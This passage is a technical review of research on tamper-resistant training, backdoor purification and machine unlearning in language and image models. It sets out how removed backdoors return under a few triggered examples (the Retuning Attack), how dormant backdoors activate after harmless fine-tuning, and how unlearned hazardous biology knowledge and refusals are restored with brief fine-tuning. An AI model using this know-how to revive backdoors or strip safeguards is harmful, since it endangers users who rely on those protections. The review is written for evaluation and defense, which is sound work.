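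The VAA model also started with a capability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and ended at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. Guessing gets about one question in four right on three of the four capability tests, so the defense had removed much of the model's measurable ability before the attack began. A developer might accept that loss for a narrow application, but few people would choose such a model for general use.

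On Qwen3, VAA gave a different kind of protection, leaving the attacker with a model of little use. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness climbed to 0.363, then fell to 0.241 by the end, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing. VAA was designed to preserve refusals rather than to destroy the model's capability, so the collapse may be an accident, but it still hinders the attack. However, the attacker could save an earlier checkpoint, when the model was already harmful but less damaged. A fair evaluation has to consider every checkpoint, because the best combination of harmfulness and capability may come well before the end.

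CTRAP is supposed to make a model's capability collapse during harmful fine-tuning, but it did so only weakly on Zephyr. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss most attackers would accept.

Both studies tested Booster on Qwen3-8B. Against the weakened attack in *TamperBench*, the tuned version held harmfulness to 0.07. In the longer runs, another version ended more harmful than it began at all three learning rates. The experiments used different Booster settings, data and judges, so their results don't contradict each other. The results are consistent with a defense that blocks weak attacks but fails against longer ones.

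The main weakness of the longer runs is that each used a single seed, and TAR's results varied a lot between seeds. This matters most for VAA on Zephyr, where the evidence of resistance is three runs with the same seed and data. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that a longer attack might also break VAA.

Some of the defenses may deserve a better test than they received. Zloczower and colleagues adapted SAM-unlearning to make models refuse harmful requests, but its developers built it to remove hazardous knowledge. They chose settings for four defenses using the same capability questions as in their plotted results, so the capability scores may be slightly too high. They also did not test any defenses that remove harmful information, such as RepNoise. All the defended models in both studies have at most 8 billion parameters, so neither study shows whether the results hold for much larger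 models.

### Claimed steps and steps found by others

Developers often report that their defenses resist fine-tuning for much longer than other researchers find. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which found that defense papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. In tests by other researchers, the best defenses lasted several hundred steps. Casper (2025), in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, gave a lower figure of a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred.

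Selective testing could produce this gap without dishonesty. Developers usually stop testing once their defense withstands the attacks on their list, while outside testers keep going until an attack works. The reduction of TAR's claim from thousands of steps to hundreds fits this pattern.

Steps are also a poor unit for comparing claims, because the number of tokens per step varies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports resistance to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, or about 30,000 tokens per step. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, a step covered at most 4,096 tokens (eight texts of up to 512), and a whole run covered fewer than 14 million. The *Deep Ignorance* attack therefore used three times as many steps as those runs, but more than twenty times as many tokens.

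O'Brien and colleagues got their result by filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. An attacker then has to teach the model something new instead of reviving what it already knows. Casper estimates that choosing training data carefully improves resistance about tenfold. The 10,000-step figure is still the developers' own, though, and it concerns knowledge rather than refusals. In their review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for knowledge of whole scientific fields but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective.

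Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) bypassed TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning, though TAR was more resistant than SEAM. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which describes tamper-resistant training as promising but so far hard to make robust.

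Even if a defense forces an attacker to train longer, the extra steps may not be much of a burden. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to run several thousand more at very little extra cost. They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle, possibly requiring tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work. Such data is much scarcer for hazardous biology than for removing refusals, where an attacker can download thousands of harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails.

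## Do removed backdoors come back in the same way?

In image classifiers, a backdoor removed by purification usually returns after a few rounds of training on a handful of triggered images. Min and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for this. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on text-only language models. In the closest experiment, researchers retrained purified models that take both images and text.

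### The Retuning Attack

Min and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, standard image collections with 10, 100 and 200 categories. They used four kinds of backdoor. BadNet puts a 3 × 3 checkerboard in one corner of the image, Blended mixes a faint noise pattern into the whole image, and SSBA hides a different pattern in every image. LC leaves the labels of the poisoned training images correct, which makes those images harder to spot. In most experiments, 5% of the training images carried the trigger, and the resulting models classified nearly all triggered images as the attacker's target category.

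Min and colleagues then purified the models with five published methods. ANP prunes neurons that seem sensitive to the backdoor. BAU, SAM and FST fine-tune the model on clean images in different ways. BTI reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to give the correct label despite it.

They added two models for comparison, a clean reference and one that had gone through exact purification, in which the defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on images that contain the true trigger but are labeled correctly. Exact purification shows what is possible, but it isn't practical because real defenders rarely know the trigger.

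The Retuning Attack trains each of these models on a small set of images, a few of which carry the true trigger and the attacker's label. For CIFAR-10, the set has 1,000 images, of which five are triggered for BadNet, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. The rest are clean and keep the model's ordinary accuracy from falling. Training lasts five epochs (passes through the set). For the two larger collections, Min and colleagues used between 10 and 35 triggered images, and doubled the set to 2,000 images for Tiny-ImageNet.

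They kept the number of triggered images low because a clean model can learn a backdoor too. Using ten BadNet images instead of five would have significantly raised the clean reference's ASR. The test therefore works only within a narrow range, with enough images to revive an old backdoor but too few to teach a new one.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a common small image network, averaged over the four backdoors:

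| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Before retuning, these models had similar ASRs, and FST's matched the clean reference's. For the Blended backdoor, very little training was enough to separate them. The retuning set contained one image with that trigger, which was used five times in training. The FST model's ASR rose from 0.8% to 99.9%, while the clean reference's rose from 0.9% to 8.1%.

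Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST across the settings in their main comparison. Four of the five researchers had developed FST, so they were reporting a weakness in their own earlier work.

Some backdoors did not return, although the paper's main text describes the relapse as universal. With BAU, the BadNet backdoor's ASR after retuning was 17.9% on ResNet-50, a larger network, compared with 100% on ResNet-18. When only 1% of the original training images had been poisoned, the ANP model's ASR for Blended stayed at 0.8%, below the clean reference's 2.8%. An evaluator who tested only one of these combinations would have thought much better of the method. All figures are averages over three seeds.

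### Changing the image instead of the weights

Min and colleagues built a second attack for someone who can send images to a deployed classifier but cannot retrain it. The attack adds a faint pattern to each triggered image. They trained a small network to choose patterns that make the purified model respond as its retuned copy would. This raised the ASR on purified classifiers by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean ones. The attacker needs a retuned copy to train the network, but only needs to query the purified model to use it. Patterns made for one purification method also partly worked against the others, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

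Min and colleagues' first version of this attack also fooled clean classifiers, evidently because it had found ordinary adversarial examples, which exist whether or not a model has ever had a backdoor. They fixed this by penalizing patterns that also fooled the model produced by exact purification, which they used as a substitute for a clean model.

The same problem affects a related result from Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They looked for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again on a purified model, testing image classifiers and CLIP, which matches images with captions. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, the changed trigger raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 2.1% to 91.5% after one purification method and from 2.4% to 96.5% after another, FST. On CLIP, it raised the average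 from 26.8% to 80.5% after purification with CleanCLIP.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the search on clean models. With full access to the weights, the attack succeeded 85.0% of the time on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 93.9% on purified ones, so most of its success in that setting can be explained without a leftover backdoor. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, at 39.8% for clean models and 71.0% for purified ones, which is better evidence that something had survived purification. These experiments don't test relearning, because the weights never change.

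To look for remains of a backdoor directly, Zhu and colleagues compared activations. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and defined a backdoor existence coefficient,

BEC = average over layers of [S(D, A) − S(C, A)] / [S(A, A) − S(C, A)]

where A is the backdoored model, D the purified model, C a clean model, and S the similarity of two models' activations on triggered images. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If the similarity to A in some layer is 0.4 for the clean model and 0.7 for the purified one, that layer contributes (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. The coefficient stayed high in many purified models whose ASR was close to zero.

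The coefficient is a poor guide to relearning, however. Zhu and colleagues found a notably high coefficient for FST and relatively low ones for SAM and BAU. In the Retuning Attack on ResNet-18, all three relapsed to above 85%, and BAU relapsed the most despite its low coefficient. The two studies used slightly different networks, but the comparison suggests that a model can have fairly few internal traces of its backdoor and still relearn it quickly.

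### The line between the backdoored and purified models

Min and colleagues wanted to know why exact purification held when the other methods did not. They took the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, and those of a purified model, W₁, and mixed them:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The mixture runs from the backdoored model at t = 0 to the purified model at t = 1. The attack success rate (ASR), measured at points in between without further training, shows how far back toward the backdoored model one has to go before the backdoor works again.

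For most purified models, the ASR of the mixture climbed above 20% about halfway along the line, once t fell below 0.5. With exact purification, the ASR was still at most 2% at that point and stayed low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed along the line, so the mixtures were all working classifiers.

Two purified models can have the same ASR even if one needs much less retraining to regain the backdoor. As an invented example, suppose a model has a single weight w, the backdoor works whenever w is above 1, and the backdoored model has w = 2. One purification method lowers w to 0.9 and another lowers it to −2, so both purified models have an ASR of zero. If we mix the backdoored and purified weights, with t as the purified share, the first mixture, 2 − 1.1t, stays above 1 until t reaches about 0.91, while the second,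 2 − 4t, reaches 1 at t = 0.25. To bring the backdoor back, retraining has to raise w by just over 0.1 in the first model and just over 3 in the second.

Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of exactly purified models with those of models from the other methods, and the ASR stayed low at every proportion. They concluded that all the methods reach the same low-ASR region of weights, separate from the region where the backdoor works, but that most stop too close to the edge of the low-ASR region.

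This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation between two measurements. The straight line is also only one of many routes back to a working backdoor, and fine-tuning may not follow it exactly. A better test would be to push a purified model further along the line and check whether it then resists retuning.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), a purification method by Min and colleagues, does this. It starts from the same training data as BTI: clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labeled. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data stops making progress once the model gives correct answers, even if its weights are still close to the backdoored ones. PAM instead computes each gradient at a point nearer to the backdoored model, where the backdoor may still work.

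For the current weights Wᵢ, one step is

d = W₀ − Wᵢ

W̃ᵢ = Wᵢ + ρ · d / ‖d‖

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − η · ∇L(W̃ᵢ)

where d points back to the backdoored model, ρ is how far to look in that direction, η is the learning rate and L is the loss on the training data. The gradient comes from W̃ᵢ, but the update applies to Wᵢ. TAR uses a similar device. The published algorithm starts at W₀, where d is zero and has no direction, so a program needs some special rule for the first step.

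In the one-weight example, ordinary fine-tuning does little to lower w further once it reaches 0.9, because the backdoor no longer works there. With ρ = 0.5, PAM computes the loss at 1.4, where the backdoor still works and the loss is high. It therefore keeps lowering w until w + 0.5 falls below 1, which leaves w below 0.5.

Increasing the distance setting ρ lowered the attack success rate after retuning, as expected. With the Blended backdoor on ResNet-18, the rate was 33.3% for ρ = 0.1, 10.1% for 0.3 and 2.7% for 0.5, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.0% to 93.3%. This supports the explanation, because only ρ changed.

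Another comparison shows that the direction of the weight shift matters as well as the data. Like PAM, SAM computes its gradient at shifted weights, but it does not shift them toward the backdoored model. When Min and colleagues combined SAM with BTI's images, the ASR after retuning was at least 92% for all four backdoors, compared with at most 8.3% for PAM.

These are the average ASRs after retuning in the main tests of PAM:

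| Images and network | Clean reference | Exact purification | PAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 10% poisoned | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 3.1% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 7.5% |

The average reaches 4.97% on CIFAR-10 and 7.48% on Tiny-ImageNet in Min and colleagues' tables, although they write that it stays below 4.5% on all three image collections. Some individual results were worse than these averages. The SSBA backdoor returned to 14.2% on ResNet-50 and 14.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, where the clean references reached 3.0% and 2.7%. PAM still did far better than the five earlier methods, which mostly ended between 40% and 100%, but on these two tests the purified model learned the backdoor noticeably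 faster than a clean one.

The larger problem is that Min and colleagues tested PAM only against the attack that had inspired it. The appendices add more networks, image datasets and poisoning rates, but the attack is always the same retuning procedure, with five epochs and a fixed learning rate for each dataset. They do not report results for longer retuning, other learning rates, or an attack designed against PAM. RepNoise and TAR had also passed their developers' tests before other researchers broke them.

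The choice of settings may also have improved PAM's results. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 for BadNet and LC and to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor a model has can't choose ρ this way. Min and colleagues suggest raising ρ for as long as accuracy on clean images stays above a threshold such as 92%, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. Results were fairly stable for ρ above 0.3, so PAM might work nearly as well with ρ chosen by this method.

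### A retraining test on a vision-language model

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, retrained purified versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. It has an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter that translates between them, and the backdoor is in the adapter. When an image carries the trigger, the backdoored model writes "you have been hacked lol" instead of a caption, or inserts those words into the caption.

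Their method, OrthoPurify, treats the backdoor as a few directions in the weights. Let ΔW be the difference between the backdoored adapter and the original public one. The defender also fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original adapter for a few steps on clean data, then compares the main directions of the two changes. Most of them nearly coincide, at angles below 30°. A few are more than 70° away from anything in the clean copy, and OrthoPurify removes every direction beyond 50°:

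W_purified = W_backdoored − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

where the columns of D are the suspicious directions. With 64 clean examples and 46 seconds of computing, this reduced the ASR of a BadNet backdoor to zero.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the purified models further on 10 to 500 poisoned examples, comparing OrthoPurify with two pruning methods, Fine-Pruning and CLP, and with no defense. The other models recovered a high attack success rate with as few as 50 poisoned examples, while OrthoPurify's rose substantially more slowly. Yang and colleagues conclude that pruning only suppresses the backdoor, while OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild it from scratch.

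The first half of that conclusion holds better for Fine-Pruning than for CLP. Fine-Pruning had reduced the BadNet ASR to 0.6%, so the backdoor's quick return does suggest that part of it remained. CLP had reduced the ASR only to 59.8%, so it had hardly removed the backdoor to begin with.

The second half needs a clean adapter as a reference, and the comparison doesn't include one. Without it, a slow return could mean that OrthoPurify removed the backdoor completely, or only that it removed more than the pruning methods did. The range of the test makes this harder to judge. Yang and colleagues had planted these backdoors with about 300 poisoned examples, 10% of a training set of 3,000. At 500 examples, an attacker has more data than it took to create the backdoor, and a clean adapter would presumably learn it too. A budget between 10 and 500 examples may separate old backdoors from new ones,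 as Min and colleagues found for image classifiers, but finding it would require testing a clean adapter at the same budgets.

The test covers two kinds of backdoor in one model, and the people who ran it had developed the method that performed best. It is also weak evidence about text-only models, because the trigger is in the image and the language model inside LLaVA stays frozen while the backdoor is planted.

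### How developers test removal in text-only models

In 2024, Min and colleagues named language models as a subject for future work. Since then, researchers have published many ways to remove backdoors from them, but they mostly report how the model behaves right after removal.

The counterpart of exact purification is overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), from *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024). The defender adds the known trigger to ordinary prompts and trains the model to give its normal answers. The same paper introduces SANDE for cases where the defender knows the backdoor's output but not its trigger, and a variant for cases where the defender knows only part of the output. *PoisonBench* (2024) independently tested OSFT and found that it neutralized backdoors that make a model mention particular names. The test counted those names in the model's answers after OSFT, which doesn't show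 whether the backdoor was removed or only suppressed.

Exact purification resisted retuning in image classifiers, so one might expect OSFT to do the same in language models. But OSFT does not even lower the ASR reliably. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared it with four other methods on two models of about 4 billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They used six backdoors, which make the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request, or insert a secret key into computer code. These are the average ASRs:

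| Method | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| OSFT | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW fine-tunes the model while encouraging consecutive layers to have similar activations. BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model, uses the differences to find suspicious components, and then fine-tunes. NEEDLE is Kim and colleagues' own method.

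OSFT's average combines very different results. On both models, it reduced the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less, while the two code backdoors stayed between 84% and 92%. The OSFT training data consisted of general instructions, whereas the code backdoors respond to requests for code. The models probably learned to ignore the trigger only in the kind of prompt they were trained on. An image classifier has one task, so exact purification doesn't face this problem. With a language model, the defender has to know the trigger and also train on the kinds of prompts in which it works.

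Kim and colleagues measured ASR, accidental triggering, general ability, safety, and how much the model's ordinary word predictions changed. None of these measurements shows how fast a backdoor would return.

The question is especially interesting for NEEDLE, because its edit is so small. Like OSFT, it requires a known trigger. It compares the model's activations with and without the trigger to find a direction b that represents the backdoor, then changes a layer's output matrix W to

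W′ = W − u · (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where u is the part of b that does not overlap with the directions the model uses for refusals. After the edit, bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix can no longer add anything to the model's activations along b. A second correction repairs side effects on refusals.

NEEDLE's first edit makes a rank-one change to each matrix, and the correction adds a change of rank at most four, so LoRA matrices of rank five could represent the exact reverse. NEEDLE also normally edits only layers 12 to 34, so anything in earlier layers that helps the model detect the trigger stays in place. These facts make NEEDLE a good candidate for a relearning test, but they don't show that a few triggered examples would restore the backdoor, since training still has to find the right change.

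Kim and colleagues also describe BEEAR, which searches for changes to the model's internal vectors that cause unwanted answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite them. BEEAR resembles the robust-basin defenses against harmful fine-tuning, so it may share their weakness against longer training.

### Removing one backdoor to remove another

Several methods from 2026 deal with unknown triggers by planting a second backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender trains the model to respond to a chosen trigger, then trains it to stop. The researchers expect this to disturb mechanisms that the planted and unknown backdoors share. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B to unlearn one known backdoor also weakened others, and the effect grew quickly with the share of training examples that contained the trigger.

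The most detailed counts come from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which covers 115 experiments on language-model agents. Planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning the second then removed almost all of those that remained. When a model had up to four original backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Removing one known backdoor from such groups also removed 52 of the 60 others.

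From the same experiments, the researchers concluded that recognizing a trigger and acting on it are separable. A purified model might therefore still recognize the trigger without responding to it. Its backdoor would then be suppressed, and the model might need only a few examples to connect the trigger to the old behavior again. The percentages measure only how the models behaved after decontamination, so they can't show whether the models still recognize the trigger.

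*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a case where this approach failed, in a model that ranks documents for search queries. The researchers planted a second backdoor that made the model rank one chosen document first for every query containing their trigger. The second backdoor's success rate rose to 100% after planting and fell to 0% after unlearning, but the original backdoor persisted. A defender who tested only the planted backdoor would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean.

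Some developers have tested their own removal methods against adaptive attacks, but at an earlier stage than the Retuning Attack. In *Plato's Form* (2026), an attacker who knows about the defense, ProtoPurify, strengthens the backdoor before purification. ProtoPurify still reduced the average ASR to 8.6% on one text-classification task and 11.1% on another when the attacker did not know the exact pattern the defense would use. This tests whether a backdoor can survive purification, while the Retuning Attack starts after purification seems to have worked. A method could therefore pass either test and fail the other.

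### Persistence and the number of triggered examples

Other studies have measured how long a backdoor in a language model survives ordinary training, with widely differing results. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports that 500 steps of training on ordinary web text removed a backdoor, however long the attacker had trained it in. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors in the largest models survived safety training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a tougher sequence, in which the user fine-tunes the model first on clean data from the backdoored task and then on programming and mathematics. All of these experiments start with a working backdoor and track whether it survives, but none tries to restore one that has been removed.

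ASR may be as incomplete a measure for language models as it is for image classifiers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), models trained on different mixtures of clean and poisoned data all reached an almost perfect ASR, but continued training on clean data weakened their backdoors at different rates.

The same work would help in applying the Retuning Attack to language models. Whether a model learned a backdoor depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples it was trained on, not on their share of the data. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total, possibly because it has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. For each model and backdoor, a tester would therefore have to find how many triggered examples a clean reference model can be trained on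 before it starts to learn the backdoor. The tester couldn't infer that number from the one to ten images that worked for CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors built to return

Everything so far assumes that someone retrains the purified model on triggered examples, but an attacker can also design a backdoor that doesn't require this retraining. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes backdoors that are inactive at first, even when the trigger is present. They become active when an unsuspecting user fine-tunes the model on harmless data, without further action by the attacker.

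Language models can have the same weakness. In earlier work, a harmful behavior stayed hidden at release and appeared only after harmless fine-tuning. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) builds on that work and proposes a defense that runs during the user's fine-tuning, because a malicious provider may control anything done before release. The defense aims to preserve the safe behavior the model showed at release.

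A model with a dormant backdoor of this kind and a successfully purified model both have an ASR near zero at release. Fine-tuning them on customer letters could produce very different results, and a user who tested the true trigger beforehand could not tell which model had the dormant backdoor.

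## If a behavior comes back, was it ever removed?

A behavior that returns after further training may never have left the weights, or the training may have taught it again from scratch. We can usually judge which is more likely from the training data. The experiments below concern refusals, hazardous knowledge and memorized text in language models. None of them involves retraining a model after backdoor removal, so they apply to backdoors only by analogy.

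One way to weigh the evidence is to ask how likely the return would be in each case:

K = P(return | something remains) / P(return | nothing remains)

Suppose a tester trains a purified model on 500 triggered examples, enough to teach the backdoor to any model. The backdoor will almost certainly return whether or not part of it remained, so K is about 1 and its return is not evidence of a remnant. Now suppose the tester trains on ordinary cooking questions instead, and the backdoor would return half the time if part of it remained but only one time in a hundred if nothing did. K is then 50, so a return is strong evidence of a remnant. If the backdoor does not return, the corresponding ratio is 0.5 / 0.99, or about a half, which is only weak evidence of removal.

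Qi and colleagues recommend such tests for claims of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular knowledge. They present the tests as a way to refute these claims, not to confirm them. The possible tests run from the weakest evidence of a remnant to the strongest:

| What the tester does | How the behavior could return without a remnant |
|---|---|
| Trains on examples of the behavior | The examples teach it |
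| Trains on related data that lacks the behavior | The model infers it, or a few examples slipped into the data |
| Trains on unrelated data | The data has some hidden connection to the behavior |
| Changes only the prompt | The prompt gives the answer away |

### Training on examples of the behavior

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then tried eleven attacks, five that change only the input and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. They report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can easily undo current unlearning methods. These are the WMDP-Bio results for five of the eight:

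| Model | Unlearning score | Accuracy before attack | After the strongest tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.00 | 70% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 65% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 71% |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 66% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 36% |

The unlearning score describes the model before any attack. For an original model M and an unlearned model M′, it is

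score = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / (W(M) − 0.25)

where W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, U is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, and 0.25 is the chance level. For representation rerouting (RR), hazardous accuracy fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so the score is 0.43 / 0.45, or 0.96. The maximum is 1. By this measure RR unlearned almost perfectly, yet an attack brought back nearly all of the knowledge.

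Che and colleagues took their fine-tuning data from two collections of biology papers, one of which was the material that the unlearning targeted. Part of the recovery could therefore be new learning. They had no clean reference, meaning a similar Llama model that had never acquired the knowledge.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that new learning can hardly explain. The paper studies a version of Zephyr-7B-β unlearned with RMU, which corrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on five samples from the forget set, the texts that the unlearning targets, raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The test has 1,273 questions, so the model gained more than 400 correct answers. The five samples were abstracts of scientific papers, which can't contain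 that many answers.

This kind of counting doesn't work for a backdoor, because a backdoor is usually a single rule that a few triggered examples can fully convey. The tester needs a clean reference instead, as in the Retuning Attack.

### Related data without the answers

Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned on the retain set, a collection of general biology texts that the unlearning should leave alone. They reasoned that training can't restore knowledge that the data doesn't contain. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the data D and the knowledge K:

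I(D; K) = H(K) − H(K | D)

H(K) is the uncertainty about K, and H(K | D) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing D. If the data contains no information about the knowledge, the two are equal and the mutual information, I, is zero. Mutual information is hard to calculate for large collections of text, so Łucki and colleagues relied on the retain and forget sets not overlapping.

They compared RMU with two other methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of hazardous answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is ordinary safety training that teaches the model to refuse and makes no attempt to erase knowledge. These are the WMDP-Bio accuracies:

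| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 10 retain samples | After 5 forget samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmless samples restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU, an unlearning method, had removed, compared with 80% for DPO, which trains the model to refuse. By this test, RMU hid the knowledge no better than DPO did. NPO resisted recovery best, but it had also reduced the model's MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%. With 1,000 retain samples, all three models recovered fully.

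For NPO and DPO, the retain samples were multiple-choice questions, so the training may mainly have taught the models to choose an answer again instead of refusing. That would still be evidence that the knowledge wasn't removed, since a model can't choose the right answers to hundreds of hazardous questions without it.

Qi and colleagues tried the same idea on the second TAR model. Using the 100-step warmup that had worked well in their other attacks, they fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps on the biology texts that TAR's developers had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. WMDP-Bio accuracy largely recovered with both TAR's own code and the standard trainer.

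This is weaker evidence than the recovery from ten samples. At 64 texts per step, the run processed 64,000 texts, counting repeats, so even a small share of hazardous material could have taught the model something. TAR's developers had once found such material in their supposedly harmless data. If the attack data had the same fault, some of the recovery was new learning.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, avoided this problem by using facts that no model could guess. They made the small language model Phi-1.5 unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten invented authors. For each author they picked one book, set aside every question and answer that mentioned it, and fine-tuned the model on some of the rest. When the unlearning was light, the model then produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. A model that had never read about these authors could not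 know the titles, so the clean reference is effectively zero.

More thorough unlearning made the titles harder to recover, perhaps because more of the knowledge was gone or because the extra training damaged the model in ways that also hindered relearning. According to Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger (2024) found something similar with RMU and two other methods when they trained models on some of the unlearned facts and recovered others not directly connected to them.

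Hu and colleagues suggest an explanation, based on an experiment with first names. They had Llama-2-7B memorize lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. The probability of the pair after some text x is

p(Anthony, Mark | x) = p(Anthony | x) · p(Mark | x, Anthony)

Unlearning lowered both factors. Hu and colleagues then trained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony", which directly raises only the first factor, but the second rose as well. The model completed the pair in every test after 17 steps of relearning if the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, but never did if it had occurred once. The new training data never contained "Mark", so the difference must come from the association the model had learned earlier, which unlearning had not removed.

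They also tested hazardous biology, using paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles and checking that these did not directly answer the test questions. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 1.27 to 6.2 for a model unlearned by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. Fluent, relevant writing also raises such ratings, so this result is weaker evidence than the missing book titles.

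### Data that seems unrelated

If the training data has nothing to do with the blocked behavior, a return is harder to explain as new learning. In the experiment with names, Hu and colleagues varied how closely the data resembled the unlearned lists:

| Data used for relearning | How often the pair returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending with "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending with "Anthony" | 9% |
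| Gibberish | 9% |
| No relearning | 0% |

Even gibberish occasionally brought the pair back. Closely related data worked far better, so a tester who uses only unrelated data could easily miss a remnant.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that such recovery depends more on shared sentence structure than on shared topic, which plays only a limited role. Earlier work had mostly explained it by topic. When the researchers varied the sentence structure of the forget set, harmless data restored the knowledge less readily, and unlearning was faster. The results with names fit this explanation, since Japanese text ending with "Anthony" worked no better than gibberish. A tester who picks data on a remote topic should therefore also check whether its sentences resemble those in the forget set.

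Qi and colleagues undid much of the RepNoise defense by training on 100 examples that contained no harmful requests or answers. They used two sets of examples. One set trains the model to answer as an "absolutely obedient agent". They also used this persona in the prompts for the harmful test questions, so the training may not explain the whole effect. The other set consists of ordinary instructions and answers that an earlier study had selected for their similarity to harmful ones, as measured using the model.

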